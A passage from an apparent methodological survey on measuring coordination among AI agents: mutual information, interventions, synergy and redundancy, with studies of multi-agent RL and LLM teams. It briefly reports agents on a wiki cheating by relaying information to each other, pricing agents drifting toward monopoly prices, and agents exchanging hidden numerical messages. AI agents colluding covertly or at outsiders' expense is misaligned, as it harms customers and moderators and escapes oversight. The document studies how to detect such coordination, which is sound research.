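The first version of the test seemed to find strong coordination, with a probability of about 0.0005 of arising by chance. But the program had discarded all pairs of edits by the same agent before running the test. The remaining 2,286,667 pairs were all by different agents, so no shuffled version could score higher. In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) were by different agents. A high share is expected with 606 agents, and it was even higher when the names were shuffled. This means that agents followed their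 own edits more often than chance would explain. Murtuza cautions that with so many agents the test has little power to detect moderate coordination.

The agents were still passing each other information. Murtuza searched the text of 13,692 edits for vocabulary the agents used, such as "relay", and found it in 4,320 of them (32%). The timing test missed this because an agent can read another's answer without making an edit, and because many agents built long pages over several consecutive edits. A positive result wouldn't have established collusion either, since volunteers who improve an article together also edit the same page within a day of each other. The evidence that these agents were cheating comes from the text of their edits.

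### Counting performance, and whose

Defenders of dependence as a sign of cooperation can answer much of this criticism, because they combine dependence with a measure of performance. Cuervo and Alzate's index multiplies dependence by the performance of the group, and PMIC raises its measure of dependence only on episodes with a high return. Two players who depend on each other but both do badly would get a low score on the index, and the loser in matching pennies would not count as a partner in a successful team.

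But the index is still zero for agents that always follow the same convention. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the two players' total points as the group's performance, the index is 0 for the pair who always cooperate, although their total of 6 is the highest. It is 4 for the pair who toss a coin to decide whether both cooperate or both defect, and 5 for the pair who take turns exploiting each other.

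Where there is some dependence, the answer turns on who belongs to the group. Lee's market makes this easy to calculate. Buyers' surplus, in the table below, is the value that customers place on their purchases beyond what they pay for them:

| Amount per period | All four firms at the competitive price | All four at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
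| Both together | 1.35 | 1.16 |

Now suppose that the firms in each market toss one shared coin every period and all raise or lower their prices by a cent depending on the result. The amounts hardly change, and the prices of any two firms have 1 bit of mutual information in both markets. If the index counts only the sellers' gains, it is more than twice as high at the monopoly price. If it counts only the buyers' surplus, it is nearly three times as high at the competitive price. If it counts everyone's gains, it is about a sixth higher at the competitive price. Since the dependence is the same in both markets, the ranking is determined entirely by whose gains are included.

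Sorting episodes by return has the same consequence. If the return were the sellers' joint profit, the store of good episodes would fill with periods of high prices, and training would steer the sellers back towards high prices.

This choice hardly arises in most of the experiments with teams and commons, because everyone whose welfare matters is one of the agents. But markets have customers, and the wiki had a volunteer moderator who spent weeks deleting the agents' pages by hand. To include such people in the measure of performance, a designer has to know who they are and how the agents' actions affect them. The designer can't learn either from the dependence between the actions.

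## Whether dependence shows that agents respond to each other

Dependence between two agents' actions doesn't show that the agents respond to each other, though most arguments for dependence as a sign of coordination assume it does. The actions can be strongly dependent when neither agent affects the other, if both respond to a common cause. An agent can also respond correctly to its partner every time while their actions share no mutual information.

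### Two drivers and a traffic light

Two cars approach a crossing, one from the south and one from the east. A traffic light shows green to each road half the time, while the other road gets red, and both drivers obey it. Whenever one car goes, the other stops, so the drivers' actions share 1 bit of mutual information. The conditional mutual information given the light is zero, and the drivers may not have seen each other.

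With the light off, the southern driver goes or stops at random, and the eastern driver watches the southern car and does the opposite. The record of the two cars' actions looks exactly as it did with the light on, and the mutual information is still 1 bit, but now one driver is responding to the other.

Recording the light does not always show whether one driver responds to the other. Suppose the light works and the southern driver always obeys it, while the eastern driver ignores it and watches the other car. The conditional mutual information is again zero, because the light determines what the southern driver does. It is positive only if the southern driver sometimes disobeys the light. If that happens one time in ten, the conditional mutual information is 0.47 bits, compared with zero if the eastern driver watches the light instead of the car.

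### Instantaneous coordination

Jaques and colleagues checked their trained agents with a measure that has these problems. The measure, which they called instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between one agent's action or message at one step and another agent's action at the next, $I(a^k_t;a^j_{t+1})$ or $I(m^k_t;a^j_{t+1})$. They pooled all the steps of the games and reported the highest value for any pair of agents.

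The delay of one step rules out the possibility that the agents just happen to move at the same moment, but a common cause that lasts for two steps could still make their actions dependent. For example, a patch of ripe apples could attract one agent now and another one step later.

Jaques and colleagues found almost no instantaneous coordination through messages among agents trained without the influence reward. Agents trained with it showed a lot, but only when the researchers restricted the calculation to steps where influence was at or above its average. An agent's influence exceeded its own average on fewer than 10% of steps. The researchers conclude that listeners respond to a speaker only when doing so is useful.

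This reading is plausible, and pooling would hide such a pattern. Suppose a listener with two actions copies the speaker on 10% of steps and ignores it on the rest. The two then match 55% of the time, and the pooled mutual information is 0.007 bits, although it is 1 bit on the steps where the listener copies. However, Jaques and colleagues found the steps where listeners responded by calculating how the listener would have acted if the speaker had sent something else. The evidence that listeners responded therefore comes mainly from this calculation, and the mutual information adds little.

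### Messages that had no effect

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) found that a related measure could be high among agents that ignored each other completely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of evidence for communication: positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, and positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. One would expect agents to learn to signal only if another agent listens.

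The agents played simple two-player games in which each player chose from two, four or eight actions. Each player had a table giving its payoff for every combination of actions, and both players saw both tables. Before acting, each sent the other one symbol, with no deduction from its payoff for sending it. The players' interests only partly overlapped, and each learned from its own payoff.

When the tables stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to use the messages. In battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places, their payoff averaged 1.5, which is what they would get by always meeting. They had settled on a convention, and their messages carried no information about their actions.

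Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs every round, so that each agent would be less sure what the other was about to do. This time the messages became informative. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, reached 0.202 in the games with two actions, compared with 0.001 for random messages. These figures appear to use natural logarithms, which would make 0.202 about 0.29 bits. One agent in particular clearly signalled what it was going to do.

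To find out whether anyone was listening, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents whose messages they scrambled. Each agent still sent a symbol, but the other received a random one in its place, so no message could ever be of use. They also tried leaving the part of the network that chooses messages untrained, and using separate networks for messages and actions. Speaker consistency came out as follows:

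| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to speaker consistency and almost none to the payoffs. In the games with two actions, payoffs averaged 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 without scrambling, so higher payoffs were evidently not the reason the agents signalled.

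The last row of the table suggests the cause. In the ordinary design, one network computes both the message and the action, and only its final layers are separate. For the agent to choose well, the shared layers must learn different representations for situations that call for different actions. The message layer receives the same representation, so the message tends to vary with the action even if that layer is untrained. The shared representation is a common cause of the message and the action within a single agent. With separate networks, most of the relation disappeared.

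Lowe and colleagues also changed the messages directly and recalculated what the receiver would do. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89.3% of the games with two actions, 97.9% of those with four, and 99.9% of those with eight. The receivers had little to gain by listening, because a network trained to predict the other agent's action from the payoff tables did about as well without the message as with it.

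The same pattern appeared when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different method. Lowe and colleagues do not think this failure is common, but they expect it could arise wherever messages and actions share layers, as they often do. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) adopted the distinction between signalling and listening and repeated the warning.

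### From messages to actions

Speaker consistency relates an agent's messages to its own actions. Lowe and colleagues did not measure the mutual information between two agents' actions, so their results do not show that dependence between actions is usually spurious.

Dependence between two agents' actions can likewise be a by-product of a shared source, even in training where it could not have been useful. Two agents' actions have more possible shared sources than one agent's message and action do, because the agents act in the same surroundings and many teams run copies of a single network, which tend to react alike to similar views. When the commons harvesters' actions seem to depend on each other, an analyst can't assume that training produced the dependence because it helped.

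The scrambling test is harder to apply to actions. A message in these games only informs the other player, so the experimenter can replace it without changing anything else. An action also changes the world. If the experimenter gives the eastern driver a false report of what the southern car is doing, the real car is still in the crossing. Scrambling reports of actions can show whether an agent uses those reports, but the agent may still respond to the actions in other ways.

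### A response that averages out

Lowe and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which instantaneous coordination is zero even though one agent responds perfectly to the other. One player always announces truthfully what it will do, and the other sees the announcement and the payoffs and picks the best reply. Because the payoffs are new in every round, each of the two actions is the best reply to a given announcement equally often on average. When many rounds are pooled, the replies are therefore statistically independent of the announcements.

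This case applies to actions as well, since the announcement always matches the action. Suppose that on half of all rounds the players profit by choosing the same action, and on the other half by choosing different ones. If the first player chooses at random and the second always does what the payoffs require, their actions match half the time, and the mutual information between them is zero bits when all rounds are pooled. Given the payoffs, it is 1 bit. Taking account of the context therefore reveals a response that pooling had hidden, whereas in the traffic light example it removed dependence that did not come from a response.

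### Changing one agent's behaviour

Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening directly with the causal influence of communication. The influence reward is based on the same quantity, which the two teams developed at about the same time. In each test game, a program tries every message the sender could have sent, keeps everything else the receiver sees the same, and calculates the mutual information between the message and the receiver's next action. The program calculates this value for each game before averaging over games, so opposite replies in different games cannot cancel out.

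The same idea works for actions, and it can separate situations that mutual information confuses:

| Situation | Mutual information between actions | Given the context the analyst recorded | Does forcing the first agent to act differently change the second's action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drivers obey the light | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |
| One driver obeys the light, the other watches the first car | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
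| Both drivers obey a light that nobody recorded | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| No light, and one driver watches the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| One player picks the best reply to the other as payoffs vary | 0 bits | 1 bit | Yes |

No combination of the two middle columns reliably predicts the last one. Calvano and colleagues used an intervention of this kind in their pricing experiments. They forced one seller to cut its price, which revealed a response that most of the price records did not contain.

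Like the influence reward, this measure depends on how much the first agent varies its behaviour. The driver who always obeys the light would score zero, even though the other driver watches that car closely. An analyst who wants to know how the second agent would react should give the first agent's possible actions equal weight.

A valid test also has to hold fixed everything else that could affect the receiver. Otherwise a third variable could influence both the message and the reply, which statisticians call a back-door path. Holding these factors fixed is easy in a one-round game. In longer games the receiver has a memory, and Jaques and colleagues point out that the test must hold that memory fixed along with the receiver's current view, because earlier events may have shaped both agents' behaviour. Holding the memory fixed requires access to the receiver's program, which researchers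 have in a simulation but outsiders seldom have in a market.

The changed input should also be one that the receiver might normally encounter. Lowe and colleagues warn against switching off a trained team's messages to see whether it does worse, since neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the missing messages meant nothing. The experimenter must also change whatever carries the information. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what was in their messages, so replacing the words would not have revealed the communication.

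Some tests of this kind do find that agents respond to each other. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) examines language models that send each other internal numerical signals instead of text. In the paper's smallest system, the receiver's accuracy was 8.6% without a message, 72.9% with one, and 9.3% with a message taken from a question with a different answer. Changing the fact given to the sender changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of cases. On a set of natural science questions, receivers scored 72.6% with no message but only 46.8% with mismatched messages, so they were relying on the messages' content.

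### Effects that take time

Lowe and colleagues ran the test only on the receiver's next action, but a message or an action may matter much later, or only in combination with others. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. With four symbols and ten steps, there are more than a million message sequences, and the program would have to play out the game for each. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of messages and following only nearby agents for a limited time, but they did not test this.

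*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) studies language models that play repeated games and talk between rounds, and measures how often they switch actions from one round to the next. Some of its experiments test one step by changing only the current message and keeping the earlier history fixed, while others rerun the whole game. For a model called Granite, communication had an effect of 73.5 percentage points over whole games, which the paper attributes more to the build-up of earlier messages and choices than to the latest message alone. A small one-step effect is therefore weak evidence that agents do not influence each other over a longer period.

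### Language models that have had no contact

Similar training can make agents act alike without any contact between them. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. In one condition, participants had no reason to match anyone else's answer. Two separate runs of the same model still gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 37% for two different models and 14% for two people. The questions had no correct answer, so neither shared knowledge nor a shared mistake can explain the models' agreement.

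Copies of a model still agreed 27% of the time when the instructions rewarded different answers, compared with 4% for people. One model, Gemma 3 27B, gave matching answers more than 90% of the time whether the instructions rewarded matching, rewarded differing or did neither.

Agents can agree often even when their actions have no mutual information. Separate runs of one model, for example, answer a given question independently, however often their answers match. As in the lever game, dependence appears when an analyst pools data from several sources, here different models, without recording which is which. If one model always says "Paris" and another always says "Tokyo", and the analyst collects equal numbers of answer pairs from each, the paired answers have 1 bit of mutual information. This falls to zero once the analyst knows which model produced each pair. The model's training is a common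 cause of both answers in a pair, like the traffic light.

Copies of a model can coordinate even when neither can respond to the other's action. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each copy in a pair that its partner was the same model, then had the pair play a single round without communicating. Each copy could still reason about what a copy of itself would do. They compared the results with those expected from independent random choices in equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible joint result in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models did nearly as badly as possible when success required the players to choose different actions.

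*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) found that one model sometimes wrote a long justification and then simply took the first option in a randomly ordered list. Two copies that do this with the same list will make the same choice without responding to each other.

A detail in the prompt can have the same effect as the traffic light. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four separate runs to decide whether to take part in something. The goal was for one third of the group to take part, and the runs could not communicate. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier that was irrelevant to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

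With a different identifier for each run, the groups did about as well as if they had chosen independently at random. When all four runs had the same identifier, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The average rate of taking part stayed the same. The actions of two runs that followed the rule exactly would have 0.92 bits of mutual information, and zero bits conditional on the identifier. Telling the runs to choose at random and independently of each other reduced the effect, but 61% and 69% of the groups were still unanimous.

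A common cause creates dependence only if it varies. In another condition, Ezaki and colleagues gave each run a different identifier, but every identifier began with a code for the same millisecond. The resulting numbers were all low, so about 95% of the GPT-6 Sol runs took part. The runs acted alike for the same reason, but their actions varied so little that the mutual information between any two runs' actions could be at most 0.29 bits.

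### Shared mistakes and shared questions

Studies of errors offer weaker evidence about shared training, because the models also face the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. But some wrong answers are much more common than others, which raises agreement even between models that err independently. If one option attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others 20% and 10%, such models will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong.

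The same study found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points in this set. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This could mean the better models are becoming more alike, or that the questions they still get wrong are the most misleading.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) supports the second explanation for a different task, in which language models had to interpret their teammates' behaviour. A statistical model used only the difficulty of interpreting each teammate and the accuracy of each language model, yet it predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if mistakes were independent. Most of the association therefore arose because some teammates were harder to interpret than others.

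The choice of measure can create correlation too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes. But it defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half of the events happen, and two forecasters guess at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of each other and of the facts, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. So the high correlations are not by themselves evidence that the models forecast alike.

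*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) looks separately at good and bad cases that models had to approve or reject. Repeated runs of one model made almost identical errors, and the errors of different models still showed substantial positive correlation. After adjustment for ability and subject, there was no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors on the bad cases than models from different families. Running the same model twice therefore adds little independent judgment, but it is uncertain how much of the similarity between different models comes from training.

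An agent's task can affect its behaviour more than its model does. *Taxi* (2026) compared how often agents took various kinds of steps while checking reports of possible software vulnerabilities. On a similarity scale where unrelated runs scored 0.23, two different models checking the same report scored 0.58, and one model checking two different reports scored 0.29. An analyst who pooled many reports would find that the agents' behaviour was dependent, mostly because they were checking the same report.

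One control is to run the same agents on the same questions without letting them communicate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, do this to judge how far to trust a group's majority answer. They estimate how strongly the agents tend to be right or wrong together, both when they communicate and when they answer separately. The separate answers show the background dependence from shared training and questions, and the difference between the two estimates reflects what communication added. Across five benchmarks, using this comparison made it easier to tell right majority answers from wrong ones.

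Comparing agents that can communicate with agents that can't suits single answers better than long games. Without communication, agents may soon make different moves and end up in different situations, and this alone may make their actions more or less dependent. To isolate the effect of a particular action, the experimenter has to return to the moment before it, change the action and let the game continue.

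## Whether good teams act alike or complement each other

Even when teammates respond to each other, the mutual information between their actions doesn't show whether they are doing the same thing or dividing the work. Two walkers who always step to the same side and two searchers who always take different rooms can both have 1 bit of mutual information. In groups of three or more, measures that compare agents two at a time can miss coordination that involves the whole group.

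Suppose three agents stand around a crate with two handles, and each decides whether to lift. They succeed if exactly two lift or none do. A single lifter tips the crate, and three get in each other's way. If 1 means lifting and 0 means standing back, a team that never fails uses only the combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110. Suppose it uses each a quarter of the time. Whether or not the first agent lifts, the second lifts half the time, so the first agent's action gives no information about the second's. The same holds for every pair, so the mutual information between any two agents' actions is zero. Yet any two agents' actions determine the third's, because the sum must be even, so together they give 1 bit of information about it.

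When three agents instead all copy the same coin flip, each pair has 1 bit of mutual information, and any two agents again determine the third. Urgun and Gungor's normalised measure, which averages over pairs, would give this copying team the highest possible score and the crate team zero. Kim and colleagues' training bonus, which adds up the pairwise values, would also give the crate team zero. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which looks for alliances in a graph of pairwise mutual information, warns that its method may miss structure like the crate team's.

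### Splitting information into parts

Williams and Beer proposed a way to separate these cases in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.$$

Redundancy (Red) is information available from either source alone, unique information ($\text{Un}_1$ or $\text{Un}_2$) is available from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) is available only from the two together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundancy and synergy with two letters. If both contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic.

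The parts must also agree with the ordinary mutual information of each source:

$$I(X_1;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2.$$

Let $Y$ be the third agent's action. In the crate team, neither of the other two agents' actions alone carries any information about $Y$, so the whole bit is synergy if no part can be negative. In the copying team, each of the other two actions alone carries 1 bit about $Y$, and both together also carry 1 bit, so the whole bit is redundancy.

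The three equations usually do not determine the four parts, so researchers have to define one of them separately. Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. A common choice sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. This can overstate the redundancy when the target has two components. Suppose the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Each coin carries 1 bit about the pair, so this rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the coins share no information. The equations then give 1 bit of synergy as well. Harder, Salge and Polani raised this objection in 2013 against Williams and Beer's own definition, which gives the same result. Other definitions count the 2 bits as unique information, one from each coin.

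A better definition may not resolve all such disputes. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three natural requirements cannot all hold: no part is negative, relabelling the outcomes leaves the parts unchanged, and information about a target with several components adds up as ordinary mutual information does. According to *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), two systems with three sources can match in every part and still differ in total information.

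Redundancy and synergy do not correspond to acting alike and dividing the work. For example, two searchers who always take different rooms carry fully redundant information about where the team is, because either one's room reveals the other's.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the decomposition to teams of language models. In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see each other's guesses and did not know how many others were playing.

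Every agent was instructed to guess the midpoint of the range that was still possible. This strategy works well for one player but poorly when all ten follow it. If the target is 84 and everyone says 8, the total of 80 is too low. If everyone then says 9, the total of 90 is too high. To reach 84, six agents could say 8 and four say 9, but they would have to choose differently after receiving the same feedback. In preliminary runs, each additional group member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, improved the odds, probably because it helped the agents to differ.

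Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The control groups received only the rules and the advice about midpoints. In the persona groups, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the remaining groups, each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

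To measure coordination, Riedl calculated how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and coded the result as high or low. Each measure relates one round to the next, so Riedl calls them time-delayed. For pair synergy, the sources are two agents' current guesses and the target is both agents' next guesses. The whole-group test uses the group's error $V$, the amount by which its total misses the hidden number:

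$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

One of Riedl's measures is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses $X_k$ do when their separate contributions are added up. The triplet measure is the mutual information between three agents' current guesses and the group's next error. Riedl also calculated how much more information about the next error the three guesses give together than the most informative pair among them.

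### What the shuffling tests can rule out

Estimates from short games tend to be too high, so Riedl compared them with estimates from shuffled records. One test swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This leaves every round's total unchanged but breaks up consistent roles, so if the score falls, it must have depended on who made which guess. The other test disturbs the timing to check whether the score depended on how guesses followed one another.

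Riedl writes in the main text that the timing test preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents. But according to the appendix, the test cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together, which also breaks up each agent's own habits.

The difference matters because pair synergy can be positive for unrelated agents. Suppose two such agents each repeat their previous choice 90% of the time. Both definitions of redundancy that Riedl uses then give 0.53 bits of synergy, for the same reason that they give positive synergy for two independent coins. A shuffle that preserves each agent's habits would give the same score, so subtracting it would correctly leave zero. If the shuffle instead reordered blocks of two rounds, subtracting its score would leave about 0.4 bits.

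The whole-group test has a similar weakness. If ten agents' guesses drift slowly and independently, the current total can predict the next total better than the separate guesses do, even though the agents don't interact. With normally distributed guesses and a correlation of 0.8 from round to round, $\Psi$ is about 0.26 bits. The test can also miss real synergy, because when several agents share the same information, it subtracts that information once for each agent. Rosas and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced the test in *Reconciling emergences* (2020), and *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) offers corrected versions.

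To guard against such errors, Riedl removed linear trends from each agent's guesses. Another check removed the behaviour expected of simulated agents that follow the midpoint rule mechanically. The p-values below, which give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, come from data without the linear trends:

| Measure | Control | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
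|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group test, p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Triplets and the next group error, p-value | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Success did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The agents' guesses carried detectable information about the next group error only when they had been told to think about others. Riedl concludes that this instruction moves a group from disorder to stable coordination. But a group that swung regularly between totals of 80 and 90 would also have a perfectly predictable error, so this measure can rise without the group getting closer to its target.

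The evidence for synergy is less consistent. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), so it must come from small differences in many groups. A slight mismatch between the real and shuffled data could produce the same pattern. For pair synergy, the result also depends on the baseline. When Riedl coded guesses into three levels instead of two and removed linear trends, the groups told to think about others showed no synergy (p = 0.991), while the other two conditions did. With the simulated agents as the baseline, only the groups told to think about others showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this baseline stricter and trusts it more, but the conclusion is still uncertain because it reverses when the baseline changes.

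A simpler statistical model, without mutual information, tested whether agents in a group consistently guessed higher or lower than one another or changed their guesses at different rates. Personas made such differences more common, and the instruction to think about others made them more common still. Yet in these same groups, a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair revealed about the next error, and Riedl describes their behaviour as "informationally redundant". These findings are compatible because agents can have different roles but carry the same information about where the group is heading, as when one always guesses 1 higher than another and both move up and down together.

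### Synergy, redundancy and success

Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 1.27, and vice versa. Riedl takes this as evidence that a good team needs both a shared aim and complementary contributions.

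The idea is plausible, since the guessing game requires agents to move towards the same total without all making the same guess, but the statistical support is thin. Groups that succeed stop playing, so Riedl calculated synergy and redundancy from the first ten rounds only, and reweighted the data to allow for the 23% of groups that had already finished. Ten rounds give only nine transitions between rounds, fewer than the 16 possible combinations of two agents' current and next choices. Corrections for small samples only partly make up for this. Riedl also assigned the instructions at random, but not the levels of synergy, so something else may have caused both the interaction and the success. In a further analysis, Riedl estimated that the instruction to think about others improved success by raising synergy, but the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

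Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and condition. Their success rates were as follows:

| Model | Control | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Giving agents personas helped Gemini and Qwen3 by more than chance would easily explain. Also telling them to think about the other agents did not clearly help any of the four models, and may have hurt Qwen3. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles when they learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, because they did not realise that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl added an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

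### Whether emergence requires synergy

Researchers often describe a team as "more than the sum of its parts", but some mean that it beats its best member and others mean that its components interact. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims cannot be compared without a common definition. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task.

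They reject the objection that simpler measures would be enough, because mutual information lumps synergy and redundancy together. They accept that the full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources and that no definition of its parts is best for every purpose, but say researchers can still use its vocabulary and calculate simpler summaries. They also ask researchers to report which parts, target, time step and definition they chose, to try a second definition, and to check their program on cases with known answers.

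The reporting rules would make claims easier to check, whether or not one accepts the definition. Requiring synergy for emergence is harder to defend. Six agents who always say 8 and four who always say 9 divide the work perfectly when the target is 84, but their guesses never vary, so they carry no information and therefore no synergy. Unrelated agents with steady habits can score above zero for synergy.

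Synergy may also be too common to single out organised teams. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, used the O-information, a measure of the balance between redundancy and synergy that *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) had introduced. For $n$ variables it is

$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(X_1,\ldots,X_n)+\sum_j\big[H(X_j)-H(X_{-j})\big],$$

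where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $X_j$. Negative values mean that synergy dominates. The crate team scores −1 and the copying team +1. When Liardi, Rosas and colleagues drew probability distributions at random, synergy dominated almost all of the large ones. Among normally distributed systems of eight variables, they needed more than 1,000 draws to find one in which redundancy dominated. They leave open whether real systems are similar. Independent agents would score exactly zero, so a negative value does indicate dependence, but a system with no purpose can easily have one.

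They also proved that redundancy is at least as great as synergy whenever each variable depends directly on at most one other. Agents that respond separately to one signal have this structure if the signal counts as one of the variables. Redundancy in such a group may therefore come from a common cause, as it does for drivers who obey the same traffic light.

Riedl and Rosas summarise the guessing experiment as showing that thinking about others shifts a group "toward synergy dominance". The original results do not support this well. Significant pair synergy was least common in the groups that thought about others, and their triplets added almost nothing to their best pairs.

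### Different roles in other teams

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people in the same game. Groups had from 2 to 17 players and at most 15 rounds. In the half of the games where players also learned how far off their total was, some people kept the same guess throughout and left the adjusting to others. The share who did so rose from 4% in small groups to 19% in large ones, where having fewer players change their guesses is most useful. None of the language models did this; they changed their guesses in most rounds and tended to overcorrect.

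Mixing different models in one group made the agents' behaviour more varied but did not help. When small groups learned the size of their error, mixed groups needed 13.8 rounds on average, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. Single-model groups needed 5.0 to 11.3, depending on the model and prompt, and people needed 4.3. Telling agents to develop consistent roles had no systematic effect. These models and Riedl's date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may divide the work better.

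Assigning roles does not always change how a team works. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, naming one agent as leader in its prompt created no detectable structure and did not reliably improve results. Roles can also develop without being assigned. In the 208 runs of *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), groups of different models developed more distinct patterns of behaviour than groups that all used the same model, and agents working alone showed almost none.

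Variety has a clearer advantage when a group pools its answers. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if they always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. But agents that discuss their answers can persuade a correct member to switch to a wrong one. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that mixing models usually improved a group's average gain but made it harder for the group to keep its best initial member's answer. Both effects arose mainly because mixed groups started with more distinct answers. The survey *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that variety in agents' values also helps only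 up to a point, after which it makes the group unstable.

### Training agents to differ

Maini and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make one model, Qwen2.5-14B, more likely to keep its guess. They rewarded it only when it repeated its previous number and gave a coherent reason. The rate at which it kept its guess rose from near zero to near 100%. Groups often did best with versions from the middle of training, which sometimes kept their guess and sometimes changed it.

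Suppose ten agents are 4 short of their target, and each can either add 1 or do nothing. If they all add 1, they overshoot by 6, and if none do, they remain 4 short. If each independently adds 1 with probability 0.4, exactly four do so about 25% of the time. The agents then divide the work although they all follow the same rule, and the mutual information between their actions, given what they already know, is zero.

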